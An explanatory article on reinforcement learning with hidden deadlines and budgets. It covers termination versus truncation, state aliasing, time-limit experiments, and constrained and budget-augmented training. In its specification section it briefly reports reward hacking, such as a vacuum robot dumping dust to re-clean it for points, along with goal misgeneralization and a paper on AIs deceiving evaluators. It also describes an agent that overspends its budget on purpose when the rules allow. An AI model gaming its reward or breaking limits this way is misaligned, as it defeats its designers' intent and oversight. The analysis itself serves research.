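# Reward specification when agents cannot see their deadlines and budgets

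## Agents, rewards and hidden limits

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. Over many attempts, called episodes, the training algorithm shifts the agent towards behaviour that earns more reward. Engineers train game-playing programs, walking robots and language-model assistants this way. Nearly all of this training runs under limits, such as a deadline that ends the episode or a fixed budget of fuel, money or computing time. A hidden limit is a deadline or budget that affects the agent's reward or ends its episode, but is missing from what the agent observes.

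An agent that cannot see its deadlines and budgets can still learn something useful. It can also fail in several ways that look alike to an observer, and telling them apart requires a few definitions, some of them decades old.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model of an agent collecting rewards is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state records where the robot is, which patches of floor are dirty and how much charge the battery holds. The actions are to move, to suck and to head for the dock. Transitions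 are partly random because a wheel can slip on the rug. The designer might give 1 point for each patch cleaned and subtract 20 if the battery dies away from the dock.

A state is Markov if, given that state and the current action, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state and reward. Leaving relevant information out of the state can easily break this condition. For example, if a cleaning robot's state omits its battery charge, the state can be the same just after the robot leaves the dock and after an hour of cleaning, even though the robot will run out of power sooner in the second case.

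A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Kaelbling and colleagues point out a second way to read the discount factor. The discounted sum equals the plain sum the agent would expect if the run stopped with probability 1 − γ at each step. So γ = 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% hazard (the probability that the episode ends at the next step, given that it has not ended yet). In this sense, a discount factor is a crude hidden deadline that arrives without warning. Because the expected time left never changes, the agent has no reason to change its strategy, and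 a stationary policy (one that takes the same action in the same state at every time step) can be optimal.

When an agent has a known, finite number of steps, its best policy depends on how many steps remain as well as on the state of its environment. A robot vacuum cleaner with two minutes left should clean the hallway rather than the far bedroom, even if the bedroom is dirtier, but it may do better to start in the bedroom if it has an hour.

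### What the agent cannot see

In an MDP, the agent always knows the state exactly. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops that assumption and adds a set of observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation after each action and resulting state. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot navigating a large office building. A corridor sometimes looks like a corner to the robot, or a T-junction like an L-junction, and the robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor.

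If this robot goes only by its latest observation, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same. This problem is called state aliasing, where two situations that need different actions look alike to the agent. A little randomness in the policy helps because the robot then sometimes does the right thing, but it needs memory to act well. The agent can keep its history, the sequence of observations and actions so far, or condense it into a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden state that it updates by Bayes' rule as observations arrive.

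This model already covers hidden limits. If the state includes the limit and the amount used so far, but the observation omits both, the problem is a POMDP. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent with no clock in these terms, because states that differ only in the time remaining look identical to it.

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares policies in a small grid world where expected accumulated cost is capped at about 0.692. When the agent sees the full state, the best policy within the cap earns a reward of 4.162. When observations are noisy and ambiguous, the best policy an approximate planner finds within the cap earns 3.426. Removing the cap without improving the observations raises the reward only to 3.898, so in this grid seeing the state increases reward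 more than removing the cap does. This result is only suggestive for hidden limits, because the planner knows the cap and the hidden information is the state of the grid.

### Two ways for an episode to end

An episode can end because the task is over or because the experimenter stopped it. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, a paper on a widely used software library of training environments, call the first termination and the second truncation. Termination depends on the state: the robot has succeeded, or it has fallen over, and after that there is nothing left to earn. Truncation is a cut from outside the task. The episode could have gone on, but time ran out. (A clock is the usual cause but not the only one. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the library's documentation, also counts a robot that strays out of bounds.)

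The distinction between termination and truncation affects training through the value estimate, which is the algorithm's prediction of the future return from a given state. After each step, a typical algorithm moves its estimate for the state the agent just left towards a target. If the episode has terminated, the target is only the last reward, r. Otherwise it is r + γv(s′), where v(s′) is the current estimate for the next state. Using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping, and truncated episodes need it because the task would have kept producing rewards after the cutoff.

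Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step and could go on doing so forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the true value of every state is 100. An algorithm that treats the time limit as a termination sets the target at the last step to 1 instead of 100, and this underestimate then spreads backwards to earlier states.

Whether the end of an episode is treated as a termination or a truncation can have a large effect on behaviour. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car that has to complete a set number of laps as fast as possible. If the finish is a termination, the car may cross the line heading for a crash, because nothing after the finish counts. If the finish is a truncation, the car has to drive as though the race continued, so it takes the last corner more safely but completes the laps somewhat more slowly.

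Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, under two different assumptions about its time limit, rewarding it for moving forward in both cases. When they made a 300-step limit part of the task and showed the agent how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, in what they call a "photo finish". When they treated the limit as just a training device and bootstrapped past it, an agent trained only on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. The tasks differed in what was assumed to happen after the limit and in whether the agent could see the time remaining. A designer who misclassifies a time limit therefore changes the task, even if the reward function stays the same.

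This mistake was common. Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, reported the end of an episode with a single signal, "done", and put the reason in a separate field that many people never read. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, which explains why Gymnasium split the signal in two, looked at the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a standard learning algorithm, in July 2022. Only one handled the difference between termination and truncation correctly.

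According to the same post, the library's default time limits count as truncations because the agent cannot see them. This works well enough as a rule of thumb for default caps, but whether the agent sees a limit is a separate question from whether the limit is part of the task. The post also treats a limit built into the task as a termination, and adds that the state must then include the time remaining. If a designer ignores that advice, the task has a hidden limit that really does end the agent's rewards. Zero is then the correct value after the cut-off, but the agent still cannot tell when the cut-off will come.

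### The four parts of a constraint

"The agent cannot see its budget" can mean several things, because a constraint has four parts: the limit itself, the running total of time or resource used so far, the rule for how much each step or action adds to that total, and the consequence of crossing the limit. For the vacuum cleaner's battery, these are the capacity, the charge already drawn, the charge that each action draws, and what happens when the battery is flat.

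Any of the four can be out of sight while the others are in plain view:

- The limit: the owner comes home at some hour and switches the robot off. The robot has a clock but no idea of the hour.
- The running total: the battery always lasts for the same amount of work, but there is no gauge. A robot with a memory could keep its own tally, provided it knew what each action costs.
- The rule: carpet drains the battery faster than tile, and nobody has told the robot. It has a gauge, so it can find this out by watching the needle, though not before its first trip across the carpet.
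- The consequence: the gauge is approaching zero, and the robot has never learned whether it will slow down or stop dead.

Published experiments differ widely in what they reveal to the agent. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to carry out tasks over many turns on a budget of tokens (the chunks of text a model produces), tool calls or steps, and tells the model its total and remaining budget at every turn. Near the other extreme, *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that an outside observer may interrupt, such as a self-driving car whose passenger takes over when the ride gets too uncomfortable. The car can observe the road, but not what annoys the passenger or how much annoyance has built up.

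| | Time limit in Pardo and colleagues | Token budget in Lamb and colleagues | Passenger in Tennenholtz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | A fixed number of steps, which the standard agent cannot see | In the prompt, and different from episode to episode | No sharp line: the chance of a stop rises with the total |
| Running total | Steps so far, out of the standard agent's sight | In view, as the budget remaining | Accumulated annoyance, out of sight |
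| Rule | One per step | The length of each turn in tokens | A cost for each situation and action, unknown to the agent |
| Consequence | The episode ends | A cut-off, zero reward or a penalty, depending on the version | The episode ends and no further reward follows |

Experiments by Lamb and colleagues show why the last row should be listed separately. One of their baseline models saw the same budget information as the others, but its reward depended only on finishing the task. Models whose reward also fell when they overspent were substantially better at succeeding within the budget. Seeing the budget therefore did little to teach a model to stay within it when overspending had no consequence. One of their reward schemes, "Trunc", stops every training attempt at the budget and scores only what the agent has achieved by then. Despite its name, this is a termination in the sense above, because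 the agent can earn nothing after the cut. The passenger's intervention is also a termination, even though it comes from a person outside the car's control system.

How much an agent can learn about a limit it never sees depends heavily on whether the limit changes between episodes. Pardo and colleagues note that if the limit is fixed, the agent needs to know only the time elapsed, which it could measure itself from the start of the episode. It can learn the limit during training. It cannot learn a varying limit this way. Lamb and colleagues draw a budget at random for each episode, and a model that could not see its budget would have to hedge across the whole range.

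Limits also differ in whether the agent's actions bring them closer. A deadline arrives whatever the agent does. A budget runs out as the agent uses it, so a frugal agent may finish every episode without finding out where the limit was, while a wasteful one reaches it constantly. The passenger's patience in Tennenholtz and colleagues' model works like a budget, but the model allows negative costs, so a stretch of good driving can restore some patience and delay the interruption.

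### What the designer wants, what the reward measures, what the policy pursues

When an agent with a hidden limit behaves badly, whether it has the wrong goal depends on which goal one means. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes the task the designer wants done, the objective the designer specifies, and what the system ends up doing.

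*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) writes the designer's preferences as one reward function, r*, and the function the agent optimizes as another, r̂. Because preferences are complex and hard to write down, r̂ only approximates r*. Agents are good at finding where the two differ. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects examples and concludes that agents maximizing a fixed objective often satisfy the task as defined but miss the task as intended. For example, a vacuum cleaner that earns a point per patch cleaned might tip its dust back onto the floor and clean it up again for more points.

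The second and the third can differ even when the written reward is fine. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that competently pursue an undesired goal that served them well in training but serves them badly in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls the two gaps goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization. CSET uses "proxy objective" for the reward as written. Here it means, more narrowly, something the trained agent pursues for its own sake because it went together with the intended objective in training.

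*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a different problem, in which the policy sees the full state but the person whose feedback trains it does not.

An agent can do badly at the goal it pursues when it cannot see a limit, and the three levels do not capture this on their own. Suppose the owner wants clean floors and the robot out of the way by the time the front door opens, the reward specifies exactly that, and the robot pursues it. If the owner keeps irregular hours that the robot cannot see, the robot will sometimes still be in the hallway when the owner arrives. It has the right goal but doesn't know when the owner will be home. Now suppose that in training the owner always came home at dusk, and the robot learned to dock when the light fades. On a dark winter afternoon it docks at four with half the floor still dirty. Two different explanations fit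 its behavior that afternoon. It may be using the light to guess the time, in which case telling it the time would fix the problem. Or it may have come to seek the dock at dusk for its own sake, in which case telling it the time would change nothing.

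## What an agent learns when its deadline is hidden

The robot that docked early on a winter afternoon could judge the time by the fading light. Without the light or a clock, it may see nothing that changes as the deadline approaches. Pardo and colleagues studied this case with the same time limit in every episode. In some of their examples, an agent without a clock can't act well whatever it learns, while in others it could act well but the missing clock corrupts its training.

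### One state, many deadlines

Under a limit of T steps, each state the agent observes stands for T different situations, one for each number of steps remaining. An agent without a clock can't tell them apart, which is a case of state aliasing. The training algorithm moves the value estimate of the same state towards the reward r alone on visits where time runs out, and towards r + γv(s′) on other visits. The estimate settles at an average, which can be wrong for every amount of time remaining.

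To an agent that can't see it, the deadline looks like a random chance that the episode will end at any step. The size of this apparent chance depends on the agent's own behavior. In an example from Pardo and colleagues, every episode has the same deadline of T steps. If the agent stays in its starting state for the whole episode, one in every T steps there ends the episode, so the chance looks like 1/T. If the agent always leaves at once, it never sees an episode end in that state, so the chance looks like zero.

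Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), proved a general result that explains this. They analysed Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. When the agent sees the full state and keeps trying every action in every state, the estimates end up the same however it behaves during training. When several hidden states share one observation, each estimate is an average over those states, weighted by how often the agent's behavior puts it in each. An agent that changes its policy during training therefore changes these weights.

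### When no memoryless policy is good

The smallest example in Pardo and colleagues' paper, the Last Moment problem, has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay and earn nothing or jump to state B and earn 1 point. It cannot leave B, and it loses 1 point for every step it spends there. The episode ends after T steps, so the best plan is to stay in A until the last step and then jump, for a total of 1 point. An agent that sees the time remaining can learn this plan.

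An agent with neither a clock nor a memory has to jump with the same probability p every time it finds itself in A. For T = 2, ignoring discounting, there are three possibilities:

- It jumps at once, with probability p, and earns 1 − 1 = 0.
- It stays and then jumps, with probability (1 − p)p, and earns 1.
- It stays twice and earns 0.

The expected return is p(1 − p), so the agent does best by staying or jumping with equal probability (p = ½), for an expected return of 0.25. Always staying and always jumping both earn 0.

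For T = 3, a jump on the first step earns −1 in total, because the agent then spends two steps in the trap. A jump on the second step earns 0 and a jump on the third earns 1. The expected return is −p + p(1 − p)² = −p²(2 − p), which is negative for every p above zero, so the best policy is never to jump. The same is true for longer limits, where early jumps lose even more. The 2018 conference text said that staying put was best for every T above 1, but Pardo and colleagues corrected the case T = 2 in a later version. Someone watching the agent at T = 3 might conclude that it doesn't value the point it could earn by jumping, even though staying put is the best policy for an agent that sees only "A".

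Singh and colleagues had shown how much aliasing can cost in general. Their example also has two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one of two actions pays R points and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action costs R points and leaves it where it is. The action that pays in one state is the one that costs in the other. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are as follows:

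| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Sees the state and always picks the paying action | 100 |
| Alternates between the two actions | 98 at worst |
| Flips a coin at every step | 0 on average |
| Always picks the same action | −98 at best |

All these gaps grow in proportion to R, so an agent that confuses just two states can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward. Randomizing recovers about half of the loss in this example. Alternating recovers nearly all of it, but as Singh and colleagues point out, a policy that changes over time requires memory of the elapsed time. An agent that counted its own steps could also solve the Last Moment problem, because T never changes.

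How much randomizing helps depends on the penalty for a wrong guess. In the Last Moment problem, randomizing adds a quarter of a point at T = 2 and nothing at T = 3, where there are more wrong moments to jump and the earliest carries a large penalty.

Finding the best memoryless policy can also be hard. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The same paper notes that memoryless policies still do fairly well in many partially observable tasks. In *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, Williams and Singh give a practical reason to study them: methods that use memory to estimate the hidden state require a lot of computation.

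### When a good policy exists but training misses it

In Pardo and colleagues' Two-Goal Gridworld, by contrast, the agent can choose the best action from its position alone, without knowing how much time is left. It starts in a random cell of a grid. Reaching one corner earns 50 points and reaching the opposite corner earns 20. Each move subtracts 1 point, and staying put subtracts nothing. The episode ends after three steps, or earlier if the agent reaches a goal. If a goal is within three moves of the starting cell, the agent should go there, and otherwise it should stay where it is.

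The researchers trained Q-learning agents on this task, using random actions and a discount factor of 0.99, until the value estimates converged. An agent that could see the time remaining learned the best policy. An agent without this information learned to head for the closest goal from every cell, including those where it could not arrive in time and would receive only the penalties for moving.

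The arithmetic shows why. A cell next to the 50-point goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49. The deadline makes no difference there, because reaching the goal ends the episode anyway. From a cell further out, the agent may have three, two or one steps left when it moves. In two thirds of cases the episode goes on and the target is −1 + 0.99v′, where v′ is the estimate for the next cell on the way. In the remaining third, time runs out and the target is −1. The average is

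v = ⅔(−1 + 0.99v′) + ⅓(−1) = −1 + 0.66v′.

The table below applies this formula outwards from the 50-point goal and compares the results with the true values for an agent that knows how many steps it has left. It ignores the 20-point goal.

| Moves to the goal | Learned without a clock | True value, three steps left | True value, one step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 0 |
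| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate for a cell three moves from the goal is much too low at the start of an episode and much too high at the end. The agent can never reach the goal from four moves away, but it still estimates that cell's value at 12 points. It estimates the value of staying there at only 0.66 × 12.0 = 7.9, so it moves.

Pardo and colleagues describe this as value leaking into states that are out of reach. The cell four moves out gets its value from the cell three moves out, which got its value partly from episodes that started there with all three steps left. Bootstrapping combines these into a four-move path, which is longer than any episode.

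Monte Carlo methods such as REINFORCE avoid this leak because they learn from the rewards the agent actually collected over a complete episode. The agent never collected the 50 points in an episode that started four moves away, so the average return from those episodes doesn't include them. Singh and colleagues give a similar example, in which two places lead to rooms that look the same, but only one room gives 2 points on the way out. One-step bootstrapping assigns both places the same value, whereas averaging complete returns assigns them different values.

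Complete returns can accurately measure how much each memoryless policy earns in the Last Moment problem, but they don't help the agent at T = 3, because even the best of those policies earns nothing.

### A queue of cars and a set of simulated robots

An agent with a deadline often needs to take more risks as time runs out. Pardo and colleagues tested this with a car stuck in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. At each step the car can stay in the queue, with a 50% chance of moving forward one slot, or try to overtake, with an 80% chance of moving forward and a 10% chance of crashing. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the exit before the episode ends.

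The right choice can change from one step to the next. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit. With one step left, it should overtake, because overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting only 50%. With two steps left, it should wait once and overtake only if the queue hasn't moved. This succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking at once and trying again if the first attempt fails without a crash.

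The researchers trained agents on this task with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm. Agents that saw the time remaining learned to adjust how much risk they took based on the time and distance left. Agents without a clock could learn only a fixed mixture of risk and caution for each position. These mixtures were all suboptimal, and they varied with the random seed, the number that sets the chance events in a training run.

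The same paper compares PPO with and without a clock on standard simulated control tasks, most of them with a limit of 1,000 steps. (The number of tasks is given as 19 in the conference text and nine in the later version.) The only change was to add the time remaining to the agent's input as one extra number, a simple case of budget augmentation. Each comparison used ten seeds. The clock improved performance and stability on several tasks, and the size of the gain depended on the discount factor.

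At γ = 0.99, the standard agent often kept pace at first and then stopped improving. On tasks where a robot has to stay upright, a clumsy agent usually falls over long before the deadline. As the agent gets better, more of its episodes reach the deadline, so the conflicting updates become more common. At γ = 1, with no discounting, the standard agent often failed badly.

Pole balancing shows why discounting makes such a difference. If an agent gets 1 point for each step the pole stays upright, a perfect agent with no discounting has 1,000 points to come at the start and almost none at the end. The pole looks much the same throughout, so an agent without a clock can learn only one value for all of these moments. At γ = 0.99, the true value is still 95 with 300 steps left and 63 with 100 left, so it hardly changes for most of the episode. In Pardo and colleagues' experiment on this task, the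 agent with a clock accurately learned how the value declines, and the agent without one slowly learned a constant.

The "photo finish" described earlier comes from the same experiments, and the hopping robot never learned it without a clock. With no discounting, it instead learned to stay in one place and collect the bonus for remaining upright. The agents with and without a clock had the same reward function, so this behavior isn't evidence of a different goal.

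These experiments don't show how often a missing clock matters in practice. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that agents without clocks often do fairly well, and suggest several reasons. The limit may be so long that the agent hardly ever reaches it, or a small discount factor may reduce the confusion. The agent may rarely meet the same state at different times. It may also see something that changes with time, such as how far it has travelled.

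### When the deadline is only a training device

The second half of the paper covers the opposite case. A designer may want a robot to walk indefinitely but still split its training into short episodes so that it practises from many positions. The time limit is then a truncation, and the agent should learn to behave as though the limit didn't exist.

The correct training target follows from splitting the return in two. From step t onwards, an agent that is never interrupted collects

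(Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹R_T) + γᵀ⁻ᵗ(R_T₊₁ + γR_T₊₂ + …).

The first bracket holds the recorded rewards from before the cutoff at step T, and the second holds the rewards that would have followed if the episode had continued. The expected value of the second bracket is the value of the state at the cutoff, which the algorithm already estimates. The algorithm can therefore replace the missing rewards with that estimate, v(S_T), multiplied by γᵀ⁻ᵗ. When an algorithm updates one step at a time, this reduces to the rule for truncations given earlier. Pardo and colleagues call the method partial-episode bootstrapping.

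The method depends on a good estimate at the cutoff. If every episode starts in the same place and stops after 50 steps, the agent may never see what happens beyond the states it can reach in 50 steps. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting states widely.

In the gridworld, this change replaces the 0.66 in the formula with 0.99. The values now fall only slightly with distance from the 50-point goal, from 49 to 47.5, 46.0 and 44.6. The agent therefore learned to go for the larger reward from everywhere, which is the best policy without a deadline. The standard agent was wrong to head for the closest goal in either case, because this wasted moves if the deadline was real and took the 20 points too often if it was not.

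Pardo and colleagues also tested the method on three simulated robotics tasks. On two walking tasks, Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, they trained agents on 300-step episodes and then tested them for up to a million steps. The agents that bootstrapped past the cutoff did significantly better than standard PPO agents. In the third task, a ball has to push a cube to a target, and a new target appears each time it succeeds. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and the test lasted 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped past the cutoff reached far more targets than the standard agent.

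Another experiment involved experience replay, in which an algorithm stores past steps in a buffer and learns from them repeatedly. Zhang and Sutton reported in 2017 that a large buffer could badly slow learning in a gridworld with a 200-step limit. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the result, averaging over 30 seeds, and then changed only how the algorithm treated time-outs. Learning became much faster, and the size of the buffer hardly mattered. Their explanation is that where time runs out depends on how the agent behaves. An agent that wanders in circles early in training fills the buffer with episodes that end in the middle of the grid, and those records are misleading later, when the agent passes straight through.

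### How much the correction matters

The 0.66 in the gridworld is 0.99 × (1 − ⅓), and the same reasoning gives a rough estimate for other limits. The earlier robot earns 1 point per step forever, so its true value at γ = 0.99 is 100. If all its situations look alike and the algorithm wrongly treats a time limit of T steps as a termination, one update in every T leaves out future reward. The estimated value v then satisfies v = 1 + γ(1 − 1/T)v, which gives 34 for a limit of 50 steps, 67 for 200 steps and 91 for 1,000 steps. This mistake therefore acts like extra discounting, and its effect shrinks as episodes get longer.

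A study by Google researchers, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), fits this pattern. The researchers trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots to compare over 50 design choices. Handling the time limit correctly made no apparent difference to performance. They suggest this is probably because all their limits were 1,000 steps, and they conclude that large limits need no special handling. However, they measured average return per episode during training, which would not show whether a robot could keep going long after the limit, the ability that Pardo and colleagues measured in their million-step tests.

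The result also may not carry over to algorithms that rely on experience replay, because Andrychowicz and colleagues studied algorithms that learn mainly from fresh experience. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) used a replay-based algorithm, TD3, and they count the handling of episode endings among the design choices that strongly affect whether simulated robots learn to move.

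*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail in reinforcement learning. That claim seems too strong for tasks with long time limits, given what Andrychowicz and colleagues found. It is easier to defend for short episodes, experience replay and agents that must keep working after the cutoff.

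The length of the cap alone can also affect results. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) investigated why several high-performing implementations of PPO gave different results. The implementations differed in three details of their code, but only the maximum number of frames per episode explained the gap. The training curves matched once every implementation used the same cap of 108,000 frames.

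### What standard software does now

Pardo and colleagues' advice about training cutoffs has since become standard practice. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applied it to walking robots. The robot's observations don't include the time, so the value estimator can learn to predict a fall but not a time-out. The researchers therefore added the expected future reward whenever an episode timed out. They also found that many implementations avoided the issue by assuming that time-outs never happen, or happen only at the end of a batch of training data.

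When the Farama Foundation split the old "done" signal into separate termination and truncation signals, it deliberately broke existing code. It had considered designs that would have let old programs run unchanged, but those programs would have kept ignoring the difference without any error message.

The newer library *Jaxnasium* (2026) also reports terminations and truncations separately, and it stores the last observation of each finished episode, which the algorithm needs to estimate the missing rewards. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast training routines, uses a value of zero after a termination and an estimated value after a truncation. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits as standard for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

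*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends episodes past their nominal limit until the discounted rewards left out of the return are negligible. With rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, about 460 extra steps bring the error in the return below 1 point.

Deadlines that belong to the task have had less of this automatic support. Gymnasium applies a time limit to its environments by default, but a designer who wants the agent to see the time has to add it. The library offers a wrapper for this, a small piece of code around the environment. SB3 Contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.common.wrappers.time_feature* provides a similar wrapper that shows the fraction of time remaining. Its test mode freezes the clock so that a designer can check whether the agent has merely memorized a timed sequence of actions.

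The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes sample code that treats an empty battery as a termination and reaching a step limit as a truncation. With these labels, the algorithm can value the last state of each episode correctly. But the labels don't change what the agent observes, so an agent that can't see its battery charge still can't tell when the battery is about to run out.

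## Hidden budgets and accumulating penalties

An agent that can't see its battery charge has a different problem from one that can't see a clock, because its own choices drain the battery. Suppose a delivery robot works for four steps. At each step it can go fast, which earns 2 points and uses one unit of its budget, or slow, which earns 1 point and uses none. Using a third unit ends the episode, and the robot loses the reward for that step. If the robot can see how much it has used, it goes fast twice and slow twice, in any order, and earns 6 points.

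Now suppose the robot sees neither its spending nor the time, and has no memory. Every step looks the same, so it can only go fast with some fixed probability p. Without the limit, it would earn 1 + p per step on average. The limit takes away part of this on the last two steps:

- On step 3, the robot has already spent two units with probability p². Going fast then earns 0 instead of 2, an average loss of p² × 2p = 2p³.
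- On step 4, it has spent exactly two units with probability 3p²(1 − p), and again loses 2 points if it goes fast. With probability p³ the episode is already over, and it loses the whole 1 + p. Together these losses come to 7p³ − 5p⁴.

The expected return is therefore 4 + 4p − 9p³ + 5p⁴, which peaks at about 5.19 near p = 0.48. Always going slow earns 4. Always going fast also earns 4, because the robot collects 2 points twice and then runs out.

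At p = 0.48, the robot overspends in 28% of episodes, leaves some budget unspent in 34% and spends exactly two units in 37%. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) describes the same dilemma in general terms: a policy that doesn't know its cumulative cost must be too cautious or risk exceeding the limit.

A robot that counted its steps could go fast on the first two and slow on the last two, but this works only because going fast always uses the same amount of the budget. Suppose the budget is 1 and the robot must never exceed it. The first step uses 0 or 1 with equal probability, and on the second step the robot can use 1 to get a reward of R. A robot that sees its spending can take the reward half the time, for an average of R/2, while a robot with only a clock can never take it. The loss grows with R, and McMahan and Zhu prove that policies that can't see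 spending can be arbitrarily bad even with one state, two actions and two steps.

### Average budgets and strict budgets

The standard model for such tasks is the constrained Markov decision process, and the standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. The model adds a cost c(s, a) for each state and action, and a budget B. The agent maximizes its expected total reward subject to

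E[c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + …] ≤ B.

This limits average spending over many episodes, but not spending in any single episode. If the robot only had to average two units, with no cut-off, it could flip a fair coin at every step and earn 6 points. Seeing how much it had spent would not raise its score.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, show how much the best policy can change when a limit must hold in every episode rather than on average. In their example, an agent can go left, which earns a point and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. With a strict limit of five units, the best plan is to go left five times and then right. A policy that sees only the current state can't track how many times it has gone left, so it can guarantee staying within the limit only by always going right, which earns nothing. With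 an average limit of five, the best policy of this kind goes left with probability 5/6. It exceeds five units in about a third of episodes, since (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.33.

Many algorithms enforce average limits by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward for each unit of budget the agent uses, and adjusting λ during training. For the delivery robot, going fast is worth 2 − λ and going slow is worth 1. The robot therefore always goes fast if λ is below 1 and always goes slow if λ is above 1. At exactly 1, both speeds are worth the same, so no value of λ by itself makes the robot go fast exactly twice.

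The value of seeing the budget therefore depends on the exact rule:

| Rule for the delivery robot | Best return, seeing spending and time | Best return, seeing neither |
|---|---|---|
| At most two units on average, no cut-off | 6 | 6 |
| Third unit ends the episode, and the robot loses that step's reward | 6 | 5.19 |
| Third unit ends the episode, but the robot keeps that step's reward | 7 | 6.28 |
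| Never more than two units | 6 | 4 |

In the third row, the robot earns 7 by overspending on purpose. On the last step it has no future reward to lose, so it goes fast whatever it has already spent. McMahan and Zhu criticize some earlier budget models for a similar reason. In those models, overspending ends the episode but the agent keeps the reward it has already earned, which gives it an incentive to take unsafe actions.

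### Why the remaining budget is enough

Budget augmentation replaces the state s with the pair (s, b), where b is the remaining budget. This budget starts at B, and after each step the agent subtracts that step's cost: b′ = b − c(s, a).

One number is enough because of what it leaves out. Take two histories that end in the same state with the same amount left. Any plan the agent follows from there has the same chances of the same rewards and costs in both cases, and it stays within the budget in both cases or in neither. The best plan is therefore the same, and the agent can forget the rest. It doesn't need the limit and the running total separately either: 30 units spent out of 40 leaves the same options as 70 out of 80. (If the task also has a deadline, the agent may still need a clock.)

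Castellano and colleagues prove this in two steps. First, they show that a record of remaining budgets contains the same information as a record of damage, since each can be worked out from the other. Then they restate the strict limit as a requirement that the expected number of overruns be zero. Because that is an average constraint, a policy that sees only the current pair (s, b) is enough.

They also work out when an action is safe. The minimal budget k*(s, a) is the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take action a in state s and still be certain of staying within the limit:

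k*(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′)].

The maximum corresponds to the worst outcome of the current action, and the minimum to the most careful behavior afterwards. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the minimal budget is the charge needed for the next move plus the charge needed to return to the dock from the worst place it might end up. The agent may take any action whose minimal budget is no more than its remaining budget. Learning k* takes relatively few samples, because the agent only needs to learn which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are.

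*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) turns budget augmentation into a wrapper for standard training environments. The wrapper adds the remaining budget to the agent's input and replaces the reward with a fixed penalty once the budget is gone. The paper proves that ordinary value estimates work on the enlarged state, so existing algorithms need almost no changes. On a pendulum swing-up task, three standard algorithms with this wrapper stayed within budget in every test episode, while methods that enforce average limits sometimes exceeded it.

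The strict guarantee holds only as the penalty goes to infinity, and in practice a larger penalty isn't always better. On a double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of bad episodes, but some reappeared at values of 10,000 and above, probably for numerical reasons. On harder robot navigation tasks, a few test episodes still exceeded the limit.

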